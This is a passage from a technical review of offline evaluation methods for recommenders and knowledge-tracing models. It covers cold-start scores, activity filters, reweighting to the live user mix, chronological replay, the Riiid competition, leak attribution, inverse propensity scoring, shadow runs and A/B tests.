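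These results also show why accuracy can mislead. The students answered 72% of questions correctly on average, and DKT's accuracy on the first five answers was 71%, so always predicting a correct answer would have done about as well. Neither of Bhattacharjee and Wayllace's papers reports this baseline for the early questions.

### Which models start well

The studies differ on which standard model does best with little history. In their 2025 paper, Bhattacharjee and Wayllace name SAKT as the early leader in the abstract and DKVMN in the conclusion. In their 2026 results, SAKT did best of the three standard models over questions 3 to 10 on 33 of the 45 sets of students. But on the 2017 data with 50 students, DKVMN led on four sets, DKT on one and SAKT on none. In the data from Park and colleagues, SAKT's AUC on the first five answers was lower than DKT's and DKVMN's. Zhang, Baker and colleagues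 found almost no difference between DKT and DKVMN and did not test SAKT.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. With about 270 test students, an AUC for the first five answers has a margin of error of roughly .03, as large as the gap between DKT and SAKT. The studies also define early predictions differently, and some use accuracy while others use AUC. A developer choosing a model for new students can't rely on published rankings and should test the candidates on students' first answers in the program where the model will run.

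### New users in generative recommendation

A generative recommender uses a language model to write the next item's identifier piece by piece. The identifier may be a title or a short code derived from the item's description. Pretraining could help these models interpret a short history, so they might suit new users. In *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them alongside two conventional sequential models, SASRec and GRU4Rec. They held out 10% of users and gave the models between one and ten past events for each. The table gives recall@10, the share of target items that appear in the top ten recommendations, for five of the models.

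| Model | Toys, known users | Toys, new users | MicroLens, known | MicroLens, new | Steam, known | Steam, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 6.7% | 4.2% | 8.4% | 5.1% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| GRU4Rec | 1.7% | 1.1% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| TIGER | 6.5% | 4.7% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| OneRec | 8.0% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 6.1% |
| DiffGRM | 8.2% | 6.0% | 8.3% | 6.1% | 8.0% | 5.8% |

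On every dataset, every model had lower recall for new users than for known ones. The three generative models in the table lost 22% to 28%, and SASRec lost 30% to 39%. On MicroLens, SASRec ranked second of the ten models for known users and fifth for new ones. Larger language models raised TIGER's scores somewhat but did not close the gap. New items were much harder than new users, and OneRec's recall for them was below 1% on all three datasets.

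The drop doesn't isolate the effect of a short history, because the models had not trained on the new users and shortening a history could also change which event became the target. The shortening may have made little difference for many users, since the average user had only about seven events to begin with. INTENT, which left new users' histories intact, found almost no difference between new and known users for SASRec. An evaluator could separate these effects by training one version of the model with the new users' earlier events and one without, then testing both on the same targets with the full history and with only the last three events.

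### Filters that select users by later activity

Even a score for first interactions can be too high if the evaluator selected test users by what they did later. The Duolingo sample, for example, contains only learners who reached the tenth row of lessons within the month. Settles and colleagues chose these learners to get data on a broad stretch of beginners' learning, including repeated practice. That suits a study of how people learn, but not an estimate of accuracy on the first day.

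The split moves the test even further from the first day. The average learner in the English track had about 1,300 words in the data, and the test began after roughly 1,150 of them. First-day behaviour may also be unusual. Klerke and colleagues got better predictions by ignoring each learner's first day of data, perhaps because people were still getting used to the app. Someone with the Duolingo files could hold out some learners and test a model on their first exercises, which have labels, but all of those learners went on to reach the tenth row.

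Recommendation researchers often make a similar selection by dropping users with fewer than five events. Suppose 1,000 customers make a second purchase and 600 of them stop before their fifth. A model puts the second purchase in its top ten for 6% of those who stop and 12% of those who continue. After the filter, the measured hit rate for second purchases is 12%, but the live rate would be 8.4%. Grouping predictions by history length can't correct this, because the people who stopped are missing from every group.

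The cold-start studies use such filters too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues required at least five events per user and per item. For *MAML-KT*, Bhattacharjee and Wayllace kept only students with at least 20 answers (30 in the 2017 data), even though their main results concern questions 3 to 15. Their test therefore excluded students who gave up after ten questions, whom a tutoring program might most want to help.

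Minimum-activity filters for users made up 28.1% of the changes to event logs that Mancino and colleagues counted in their survey. About 39% of the papers did not explicitly describe how they prepared their data, so the true share may differ.

The number of events that remain is a poor guide to how many people a filter removes. The bachelor's thesis *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (Winter, 2025) applied different minimums to five datasets. Gowalla records people's visits to places.

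| Dataset | Users left, minimum 5 | Events left, minimum 5 | Users left, minimum 20 | Events left, minimum 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 75% | 98% | 35% | 83% |
| MovieLens | 50% | 91% | 15% | 61% |
| Amazon CDs | 28% | 84% | 7% | 60% |
| Amazon toys | 25% | 83% | 7% | 61% |
| Yelp | 14% | 58% | 2% | 27% |

These figures overstate the loss in the original datasets, because Winter first dropped low ratings and took a random sample of 3 million events from each dataset. This shortened people's histories, from an average of 102 ratings to 11 in MovieLens. But filters can be just as severe without sampling. *Leveraging Code-Mixed Product Metadata and User Feedback for Personalized Recommendation* (2026) required at least ten events per user and three per item, which left 33% of the events but only 4.2% of the users in its data from the shopping site Daraz Bangladesh.

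### How much the filters change scores

Beel and Brunel (2019), in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, measured the effect of excluding users with few ratings from MovieLens, whose standard versions omit anyone with fewer than 20. One of the site's founders told them that researchers needed enough ratings per person for training and testing, and that people's first ratings depended heavily on which films the site had shown them at sign-up. Beel and Brunel used an unfiltered version, in which people with fewer than 20 ratings were 42% of users but gave 5% of ratings.

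They ran six recommenders and calculated the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The average RMSE was 1.03 for people with fewer than 20 ratings and .84 for the rest. Because they ran the recommenders separately on each group, part of this gap may come from the small amount of training data in the first group. On the unfiltered data, the RMSE was .86, so the filter made the error look about 2% smaller. The ranking of the recommenders stayed the same.

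The 2% is small because active users dominate an average over ratings. If each user counted equally, and errors within each group did not depend on the number of ratings, the RMSE would be the square root of .42 × 1.03² + .58 × .84², or about .92. The filtered score of .84 would then be 9% too low. How much the filter matters therefore depends on whether the service needs the error for a typical rating or a typical person.

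Winter found that mild filters didn't consistently inflate scores. With a minimum of five events in both training and testing, average NDCG@10 rose by 25% for one model and fell by more than 20% for another. With a minimum of 100, the scores of five conventional recommenders rose by 21% to 96%. But the score of random recommendations also rose, to more than nine times its unfiltered value, so better predictions can't be the whole explanation. Winter held out 20% of each user's events, which means 20 targets for someone with 100 events but only one for someone with five. With more targets, even random recommendations get a higher NDCG@10 on average.

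Winter also took the models trained on filtered data and tested them on unfiltered users. Those results are hard to interpret because one model's average score was almost 14 times as high as in the first experiment. The direct evidence on activity filters therefore doesn't support a standard correction. An evaluator can instead remove inactive users from the training data if that helps the model, keep everyone in the test, and report the score with and without the inactive users.

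### Reweighting to the live mix

If a test includes new users but too few of them, the evaluator can correct the mix. Suppose a model's hit rate is .10 for new users and .20 for everyone else, and new users account for 5% of test events but 40% of live requests.

| | Share from new users | Calculation | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 5% | .05 × .10 + .95 × .20 | .195 |
| Live service | 40% | .40 × .10 + .60 × .20 | .16 |

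In general, the estimate is the sum of *w*ₖ*s*ₖ over all groups, where *w*ₖ is group *k*'s share of live requests and *s*ₖ is its test score. Weighted tests have been used in recommendation before. *Reducing offline evaluation bias of collaborative filtering algorithms* (2015) used weights to correct for a different problem, the influence that a running recommender has on what people choose.

Reweighting can change which model is best. Suppose a second model has a hit rate of .15 for new users and .18 for others. Its overall hit rate is lower than the first model's in the test (.179 against .195) but higher in live use (.168 against .16). The second model is better whenever new users make up more than about 29% of requests.

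Each user group's share of live traffic should come from the request log, not the purchase log, because many new visitors leave without buying anything. The shares also have to be counted in the same unit that the score is averaged over, such as users or ratings. In the MovieLens data, people with few ratings were 42% of users but gave 5% of ratings, so weighting a per-rating score by share of users would give a very different result.

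The calculation assumes that each group's hit rate is the same in the test and in live use, which may not hold if the groups are broad. Suppose "new" means fewer than five past events, and the model's hit rate is .04 on a person's first request and .12 on the next four. If first requests make up a quarter of new-user events in the test but three quarters in live use, the group's hit rate falls from .10 to .06, and the overall live estimate falls from .16 to .144. Using separate groups for zero, one and two past events would largely avoid this error. It would not help if the test excluded people who soon left, because those who stayed may be easier to predict at every point in their history.

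Giving a small group more weight also makes the result less precise. With 2,000 independent test events, only 100 come from new users, and reweighting raises the 95% margin of error from about .017 to about .026. The best remedy is to include more new users in the test.

If a filter has removed all new users from the test data, reweighting the remaining users can't correct for their absence. Suppose new users make 40% of requests and the hit rate for the others is .20. The live hit rate could then be anywhere from .12 to .52. If we assume new users are no easier to predict than the others, the range narrows to between .12 and .20.

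The method works for any score that averages over events, including accuracy and NDCG with one target per event. For RMSE, the evaluator has to average the squared errors before taking the square root. AUC compares pairs of events, and some of these pair a new user's event with an established user's, so the pooled AUC can't be calculated from the two groups' AUCs alone.

The evaluator can instead weight the individual predictions. With the shares above, each event from a new user gets a weight of .40/.05 = 8, and each other event gets .60/.95 = .63. The reweighted AUC is the weighted share of positive-negative pairs that the model ranks correctly, where each pair's weight is the product of its two events' weights. A pair of events from new users therefore has a weight of 64, and a mixed pair has a weight of about 5. This method assumes that each group has the same share of positive cases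 in live use as in the test data. The evaluator should also report each group's own AUC, because a model can raise the pooled figure just by predicting more mistakes for new students than for established ones.

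## Replaying the log in order and comparing with live results

Reweighting corrects the mix of users, but a test with a single cutoff still scores one fixed model. Most live services keep receiving outcomes and retraining their models. A replay test imitates this by going through the log in calendar order and giving the model each piece of information only when the live system would have had it.

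### One pass through the log

The evaluator first puts all prediction requests, outcome arrivals and scheduled retrainings in one list sorted by time. The software then works through the list.

- At a request, the model makes a prediction from the values readable at that moment, and the software saves it.
- When an outcome arrives, the software scores the saved prediction and adds the outcome to the user's history.
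- At a retraining, the usual training code runs on everything that has arrived so far. The new parameters go into use only after the time that training would have taken.

Suppose a tutoring program retrains every night, and a student called Nora answers three questions on Monday. The program marks the first and third immediately, but a teacher has to mark the second.

| Time | Entry in the list | Marks in Nora's history afterwards | Nora's marks used in training so far |
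|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Request for question 1 | None | None |
| Monday 09:01 | Mark for question 1 arrives | 1 | None |
| Monday 09:02 | Request for question 2 | 1 | None |
| Monday 09:10 | Request for question 3 | 1 | None |
| Monday 09:11 | Mark for question 3 arrives | 1 and 3 | None |
| Tuesday 02:00 | Retraining | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Tuesday 10:00 | Mark for question 2 arrives | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
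| Wednesday 02:00 | Retraining | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

A global cutoff with successive targets is the same procedure with only one training run and, usually, no delays.

The software can't detect a value that someone added to a row later, such as Nora's response time, so a replay still requires either auditing every field or using inputs that the live system saved.

### The timeline scheme

Ji and colleagues propose a test of this kind, called the timeline scheme. The evaluator chooses the test events by any rule, such as each user's last event or a random sample, and the model learns from the other events in calendar order. At each test event, the model predicts from what it has learned so far and may recommend only items available at that point. Even a leave-one-out test can work this way. If Ana's last purchase was in March, the model would predict it after learning from Ben's purchases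 up to that point, and would learn from Ben's later purchases afterwards.

Some researchers replay the log in order instead of using a single cutoff because the length of the test period is hard to choose. A short period may have too few test events, and over a long one, tastes and catalogues change while the model stays the same.

In the strictest version, which data stream researchers call prequential evaluation, the model predicts each event before training on it. A looser version uses a sliding window, in which the model trains on all events so far, predicts the following week, then trains again with that week included, and repeats this each week. Ji and colleagues say their scheme requires incremental models, which can learn from new events without starting again. With weekly windows, however, a developer could also retrain an ordinary model from scratch each time, using more computation.

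Few researchers test this way. Sun classified 88 papers from the 2020 to 2022 meetings of the main conference on recommender systems and found only four (4.5%) that used sliding windows. Another 15 (17%) simulated an online process, mostly because they studied algorithms that learn by trial and error, which require it.

Sliding windows can change a test's conclusions. *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems* (Jeunen, 2019) describes earlier work in which respecting the order of events changed the methods' scores, the ratios between those scores and the methods' ranking. That work covered one dataset, one measure and a small selection of traditional methods.

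### How RecNextEval releases the data

*RecNextEval* implements the windowed version. The tool holds the data and the model's code must request it, so the code can't read later events by mistake. In the paper's example, the model first receives all events from January and February. For March, it receives a list of users and the exact time of each request, and submits its recommendations. The tool scores them and then releases all of March's events, which the model learns from before April. The evaluator decides whether to include users and items that the model hasn't seen.

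This prevents the leak between users, but it withholds some of each user's own history. Suppose a customer buys a tent on 3 March and a sleeping bag on 4 March. With monthly windows, the model has to predict both purchases from the history up to the end of February, although a live shop would have recorded the tent purchase before recommending the sleeping bag. The model also gets the list of request times too early, so a request on 30 March reveals at the start of the month that the customer will come back. Shorter windows reduce both problems. As it stands, the tool suits a service that computes its recommendations in batches, such as a shop that sends a monthly email.

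The tool combines the windows in two ways. The macro average weights each window equally, and the micro average weights each user in each window equally. Suppose a model has a hit rate of .30 in a quiet month with 100 users and .10 in a busy month with 900. The macro average is .20, and the micro average is (100 × .30 + 900 × .10)/1,000 = .12. The micro average is the better estimate of the hit rate for a typical user of the service. A large gap between the two is a reason to look at the months separately.

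As a demonstration, the developers ran three simple methods on 100,000 MovieLens ratings over seven windows. Hit rates varied between windows, so the results of a test with one cutoff could have depended on the date chosen. Methods based on recent popularity remained competitive, which fits Sun's argument that the usual popularity baseline is too weak.

### What repeated training costs

*RecNextEval* warns that windowed tests and incremental learning take a lot of computation. Suppose one training run takes two hours and a developer wants to compare 20 settings. With a single cutoff, this takes 40 hours. Repeating the comparison for each of 26 weekly windows takes 1,040 hours, or about 43 days on one machine. If the developer chooses the settings once, on data from before the first window, and then retrains only the best version each week, the total is 40 + 52 = 92 hours.

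The plan that needs less computing relies on the best settings staying the same for half a year. *Next Period Recommendation Reality Check* (2021) instead chooses them again for every test period. Its task is to predict everything a user will interact with in the next month. If a test uses data from January to August, each model trains on January to June 25 times, with different settings each time, and the settings that best predict July are chosen. The model then trains again on January to July with those settings and predicts August. This takes 26 training runs per model for each test month.

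Replay with frequent retraining is therefore most useful for comparing a few finalists. A test with a single time cutoff can eliminate the weaker candidates first, as long as its targets match what the live service has to predict.

### The 2020 Riiid competition

The largest public example in education was a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Riiid, the company behind the tutoring app Santa, asked participants to predict whether students preparing for TOEIC, an English test, would answer questions correctly. *LSTM-SAKT* (Oya and Morishima, 2021) reports that the competition ran from 16 October 2020 to 7 January 2021 and attracted 3,395 teams. Oya and Morishima's team came second.

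*Riiid! Answer Correctness Prediction*, a set of slides by Kink, Korotkova and colleagues, who were participants, describes how the test worked. Participants could download more than 101 million rows of training data, but the 2.5 million test rows stayed hidden. Teams had to submit their code to Kaggle, where a module delivered the test rows in chronological batches and collected the predictions. The test rows were later than the training data and included new students but no new questions.

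*Riiid! Answer Correctness Prediction Kaggle Challenge* (Le Tran, 2021), an account of the fourth-placed entry, describes keeping each student's latest 512 activities in memory during the test and updating them at every step before predicting the next questions. The Duolingo test, by contrast, withheld recent marks. Le Tran does not say how long after a prediction the marks became available in the Riiid test, so it is unclear whether the delay matched the one in the app. The account describes updating only the histories, without retraining the model.

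According to the field descriptions on a GitHub project page, also called *Riiid! Answer Correctness Prediction*, each row in the organisers' data gives the student's average response time for the previous group of questions. It also records whether the student saw an explanation for that group. Both values are therefore known when the app presents the next question.

Santa often presents several questions together, and the student must answer them all before seeing any solutions. Suppose a student gets questions 1 and 2 together, then questions 3, 4 and 5. A prediction for question 4 can use the marks for questions 1 and 2, but not the mark for question 3. Ordinary training code would include that mark because it gives the model everything up to the previous row. Oya and Morishima avoided this by predicting the marks for questions 3, 4 and 5 from the state of their recurrent network after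 question 2, and by blocking marks from the same group in the attention part of their model. They did not report how much the leak would have added to their score.

Competitors' code also had to finish the whole test within nine hours. Le Tran's took about 8.5, or roughly 80 rows a second. To finish in time, Le Tran halved the model's history from 1,024 activities to 512. An ordinary offline test would have measured accuracy with the longer history, which this model could not have used under the time limit.

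### How well participants' own tests matched the replay

The published times count from each student's own first event, so they don't show which student's answers came first. Participants therefore couldn't reproduce the hidden test exactly and had to create their own validation data. *Last Query Transformer RNN for knowledge tracing* (Jeon, 2021), the winner's account, describes training on 95% of students and validating on the other 5%. Le Tran held out 2.5% of the training data, using another participant's method. The table also includes a simple linear model from the slides by Kink and colleagues. Kaggle published scores on one part of the hidden test during the competition and on the other part at the end.

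| Model | AUC on own validation data | AUC on the public part | AUC on the final part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon, single model | About .8165 | .816 | .818 |
| Le Tran | .818 | Not given | .817 |
| Linear model | .72 | .74 | Not given |

The two leading entries' validation scores were within .002 of their hidden test scores. Jeon's scores were this close even though the validation data contained only new students, while the hidden test followed the calendar and included returning students. With this much data and a model that works from histories, the choice between these two tests made little difference to the score.

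Two successful entries are a small and favourable sample, since teams whose validation misled them were less likely to finish near the top. Opposing effects may also have cancelled out. Le Tran's model had shorter histories in the hidden test than in training, which probably reduced its accuracy, but Le Tran also trained the final version on the validation data, which may have increased it. Le Tran calculated each question's difficulty from the whole training table, apparently including the validation rows. Those rows were only 2.5% of the table, so they can't have changed most questions' averages by much.

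The linear model's validation score was too low by .02. Its inputs included the student's identifier, and its developers trained it on the first 90 million rows and validated it on the rest. If the file lists one student after another, almost all of the validation rows came from students who weren't in the training data, while many students in the hidden test were. The split would then have made prediction harder in validation than in the live service.

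The competition does not show how well the models predicted new students' answers, because Jeon, Le Tran, and Oya and Morishima all report a single AUC for all students combined. It also included no new questions, so the result applies only to services that rarely add any.

### Correcting one flaw at a time

When a realistic replay gives a much lower score than an earlier test, the developer usually wants to know which flaw was responsible. Developers usually correct the flaws one at a time and record how much the score drops each time, but the drop attributed to each flaw depends on the order of the corrections. Suppose a recommender's test has two flaws. Flaw A is a popularity count that includes later purchases, and flaw B is training on other users' later events. The hit rates are as follows.

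| Version of the test | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Both flaws | .30 |
| Without A | .26 |
| Without B | .25 |
| Without either | .18 |

The total inflation is .12. If the developer corrects A first, A accounts for .04 and B for the remaining .08. If the developer corrects B first, B accounts for .05 and A for the remaining .07.

For example, suppose there are 100 test events and the flaws only ever add hits. Eighteen events are hits without any leak, four are hits only because of A, and five only because of B. Another three are hits if either flaw is present, perhaps because both reveal that a certain fan will sell well in the summer. Those three stop being hits only once both flaws are corrected, so all three are attributed to whichever flaw the developer corrects second.

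Conversely, a model may be able to use leaked marks only when it also has the question numbers. Removing either one then eliminates the whole gain, so whichever correction is made first accounts for all of it and the second has no further effect.

The right figure depends on the purpose. If a team has time to correct only A, it should expect the score to fall by .04. If someone else's test has flaw A but not B, its score is too high by .07. For a summary that doesn't depend on the order of correction, the developer can average over both orders, which gives .055 for A and .065 for B. Only the .18 is an estimate of live performance.

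Testing every combination of flaws takes eight versions for three flaws and 1,024 for ten. A practical compromise is to run the test with all the flaws, with none, with each flaw removed on its own, and with each flaw present on its own. For ten flaws, this takes 22 versions.

The developer should score all versions on the same test events and, in each version, correct the flaw in training and validation as well as in the test. If a correction changes the test events, the developer should first score the old model on the new events, so that a drop caused by harder events isn't mistaken for the effect of removing a leak. Small differences should be checked with repeated training runs, because with 2,000 test events, the gap between hit rates of .26 and .25 is only 20 hits.

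*Flood Warning* measured its effects in only one order, starting with the size of the training set. Each effect might have accounted for a different share of the falls if the paper had changed the split first.

### Warning signs

Evaluators can look for signs of a leak before running all these versions, although each sign can also have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Possible flaw | Harmless explanation | What to check |
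|---|---|---|---|
| One input provides nearly all the accuracy | It contains the label or a later value | The input is legitimate and very informative | When the live system could first read it |
| The model recommends items that did not exist yet | Training included later events | The log's first event for an old item is not its release | The items' launch dates |
| The score falls sharply after the cutoff | The test before the cutoff leaked | People's behaviour changed | Whether a simple method that needs no training also scores lower |
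| The score is highest for questions with few answers | Averages include the answer being predicted | Those questions are easier to predict | The score with averages from earlier answers only |

Ji and colleagues regard recommendations of future items as strong evidence that a test is invalid. They advise against just deleting these items from the lists before scoring, because the model has still learned from later events, which may have changed how it ranks the older items.

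A test without future items can also leak. BPR recommended almost none on MovieLens, but later data still changed its hit rate.

### Offline scores and live experiments

The best way to check an offline score is to compare it with the result of an A/B test, a live experiment in which a service randomly assigns users to different versions of a system. According to Jeunen, several studies found that traditional offline tests often contradicted A/B tests. Jeunen doesn't report how often or by how much they disagreed, and doesn't separate leakage from other possible causes.

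Jeunen also cites a more encouraging study, in which offline estimates for a music playlist recommender correlated with the results of a series of A/B tests. But the system recorded the probability of each choice it made, which allowed the researchers to correct for its influence on the log. Jeunen calls the setting idealised and doubts that the method would transfer easily to other services.

The studies that compared splits used only stored data, so they can't show which split best predicts live results. Jeunen raises the same concern about sliding windows and calls for a study that compares them with A/B tests. The Riiid test measured only how well models predicted answers that students had already given. The case for replay as a better predictor is therefore based mainly on its design.

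A service that has run A/B tests can use them to check whether replay predicts live results. For each test, the evaluator replays the log using only data from before the experiment, notes which version scores higher, and checks whether that version won. This takes many experiments, because tossing a coin would pick the winner in at least nine out of twelve about 7% of the time.

In education, a prediction often determines how much practice a student gets, and an accuracy score doesn't measure the effect of that decision. *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* tested such decisions on simulated students. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing stopped their practice much earlier than a simpler "Streak" model did, and the researchers traced this to a bug in their code. Simulations can reveal such faults before a classroom trial, but they can't show how much real students would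 learn.

### How the old system shaped the log

A better split can keep future information out of a test, but it can't show what people would have done if the service had offered them something else. Suppose a shop shows every visitor a lamp, and 12 in 100 buy it. If it had shown them a fan instead, 20 in 100 would have bought it. Because the log contains only lamp purchases, even a perfect replay would favour a copy of the old system, which predicts every purchase correctly, over a better model that ranks the fan first and gets no hits.

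Jeunen explains that the problem is smaller when the new model resembles the old one. If both recommend the same items, the log shows how people really responded to the new model's choices. Jeunen proposes measuring the resemblance as the share of the old system's recommendations that the new model would also have made. If the new model would have made five out of ten, the similarity is .5. Jeunen suggests dividing the new model's score by this figure, so a score of .06 becomes .12. This assumes that people would have liked the items they never saw as much as the ones they saw, but they might have liked them more or less.

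A better correction is possible when the old system chose partly at random and recorded its probabilities. Each logged choice is weighted by the probability that the new system would make it, divided by the probability that the old system would. For example, if a news site showed article A with a probability of .8 and article B with a probability of .2, and the new system would reverse these, each logged display of A gets a weight of .25 and each display of B gets a weight of 4.

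| Article | Times shown | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | .2/.8 = .25 | 20 |
| B | 200 | 40 | .8/.2 = 4 | 160 |

The old system's click rate was 120/1,000 = .12. The estimate for the new system is 180/1,000 = .18.

This method, called inverse propensity scoring, becomes unreliable when the old system rarely made the new system's choices. If the site had shown B only twice in 1,000 requests, each click on B would have a weight of 500, and one extra click would raise the estimate by .50. If the site had never shown B, the log would contain no clicks on B to weight. Many live systems always show their highest-ranked items, so their logs don't allow this correction.

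The same problem affects tutoring programs. If a program gives hard questions only to strong students, its log has no data for testing how well a model predicts weak students' answers to hard questions. A new model that selects the questions would also change what students practise, and so what they know by the next question.

### Shadow running

A service can run a new model in shadow mode before acting on its predictions. The new model receives a copy of each live request and makes a prediction, but users still see only the old system's choices. The service saves the predictions and scores them when the outcomes arrive.

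A live test provides the conditions that a replay has to reconstruct. The model receives inputs with their actual delays and gaps, and the service can measure whether it responds in time. Later events can't leak into the inputs because they haven't happened yet. The test also includes the actual mix of users, including people who leave after a single visit.

Afterwards, the evaluator can replay the same two weeks and compare each prediction with the live one. If the model and its inputs are the same, the predictions should match, apart from any randomness in the model. If 300 of 10,000 predictions differ, and all 300 are for students whose tablets had been offline, the replay probably gave the model those students' marks before the live system had received them.

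For a knowledge tracing model, a shadow run measures live accuracy on the questions that the current program selects. For a recommender, a shadow run has the same limit as the log. If the new model ranks the fan first but the shop shows the lamp, the shadow run doesn't show whether the customer would have bought the fan.

### Randomised comparison

An A/B test can answer that question because some people see the new model's choices. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference beyond chance comes from the system they used. The service should randomize by person rather than by request, because a recommendation on Monday can affect what the same person does on Tuesday.

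A shop running one of these experiments needs about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% in the share of visitors who buy something. It also has to expose one group to a model that may be worse. Sun therefore describes offline tests as a way to eliminate unsuitable candidates before an online test.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the number of people. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work warning that a high click rate may not lead to more revenue. In a tutoring program, comparing the two models' AUCs would be misleading, because each model would predict answers to the questions it had selected. A good model might choose questions that each student has about an even chance of getting right. Its predictions would then all be close to .5, and its AUC would be low even if the students learned more. Giving both groups the same test at the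 end of the course would be a fairer comparison.

If the developer retrains both models on everyone's data, the old model also learns from purchases that the new one encouraged, which can obscure the difference between the groups. The developer can prevent this by training each model only on its own group's data, although each then has less data.

An A/B test measures the whole system's effect on the people who took part, during the weeks it ran. If the new model does worse than its offline score suggested, the test alone doesn't show whether the cause was a leak, a slow response or a change in what people saw. A shadow run on the control group during the same weeks can narrow this down. If the model's predictions are also poor there, the offline test was probably flawed. If they are as accurate as expected, the shortfall more likely came from how people responded to the new choices.
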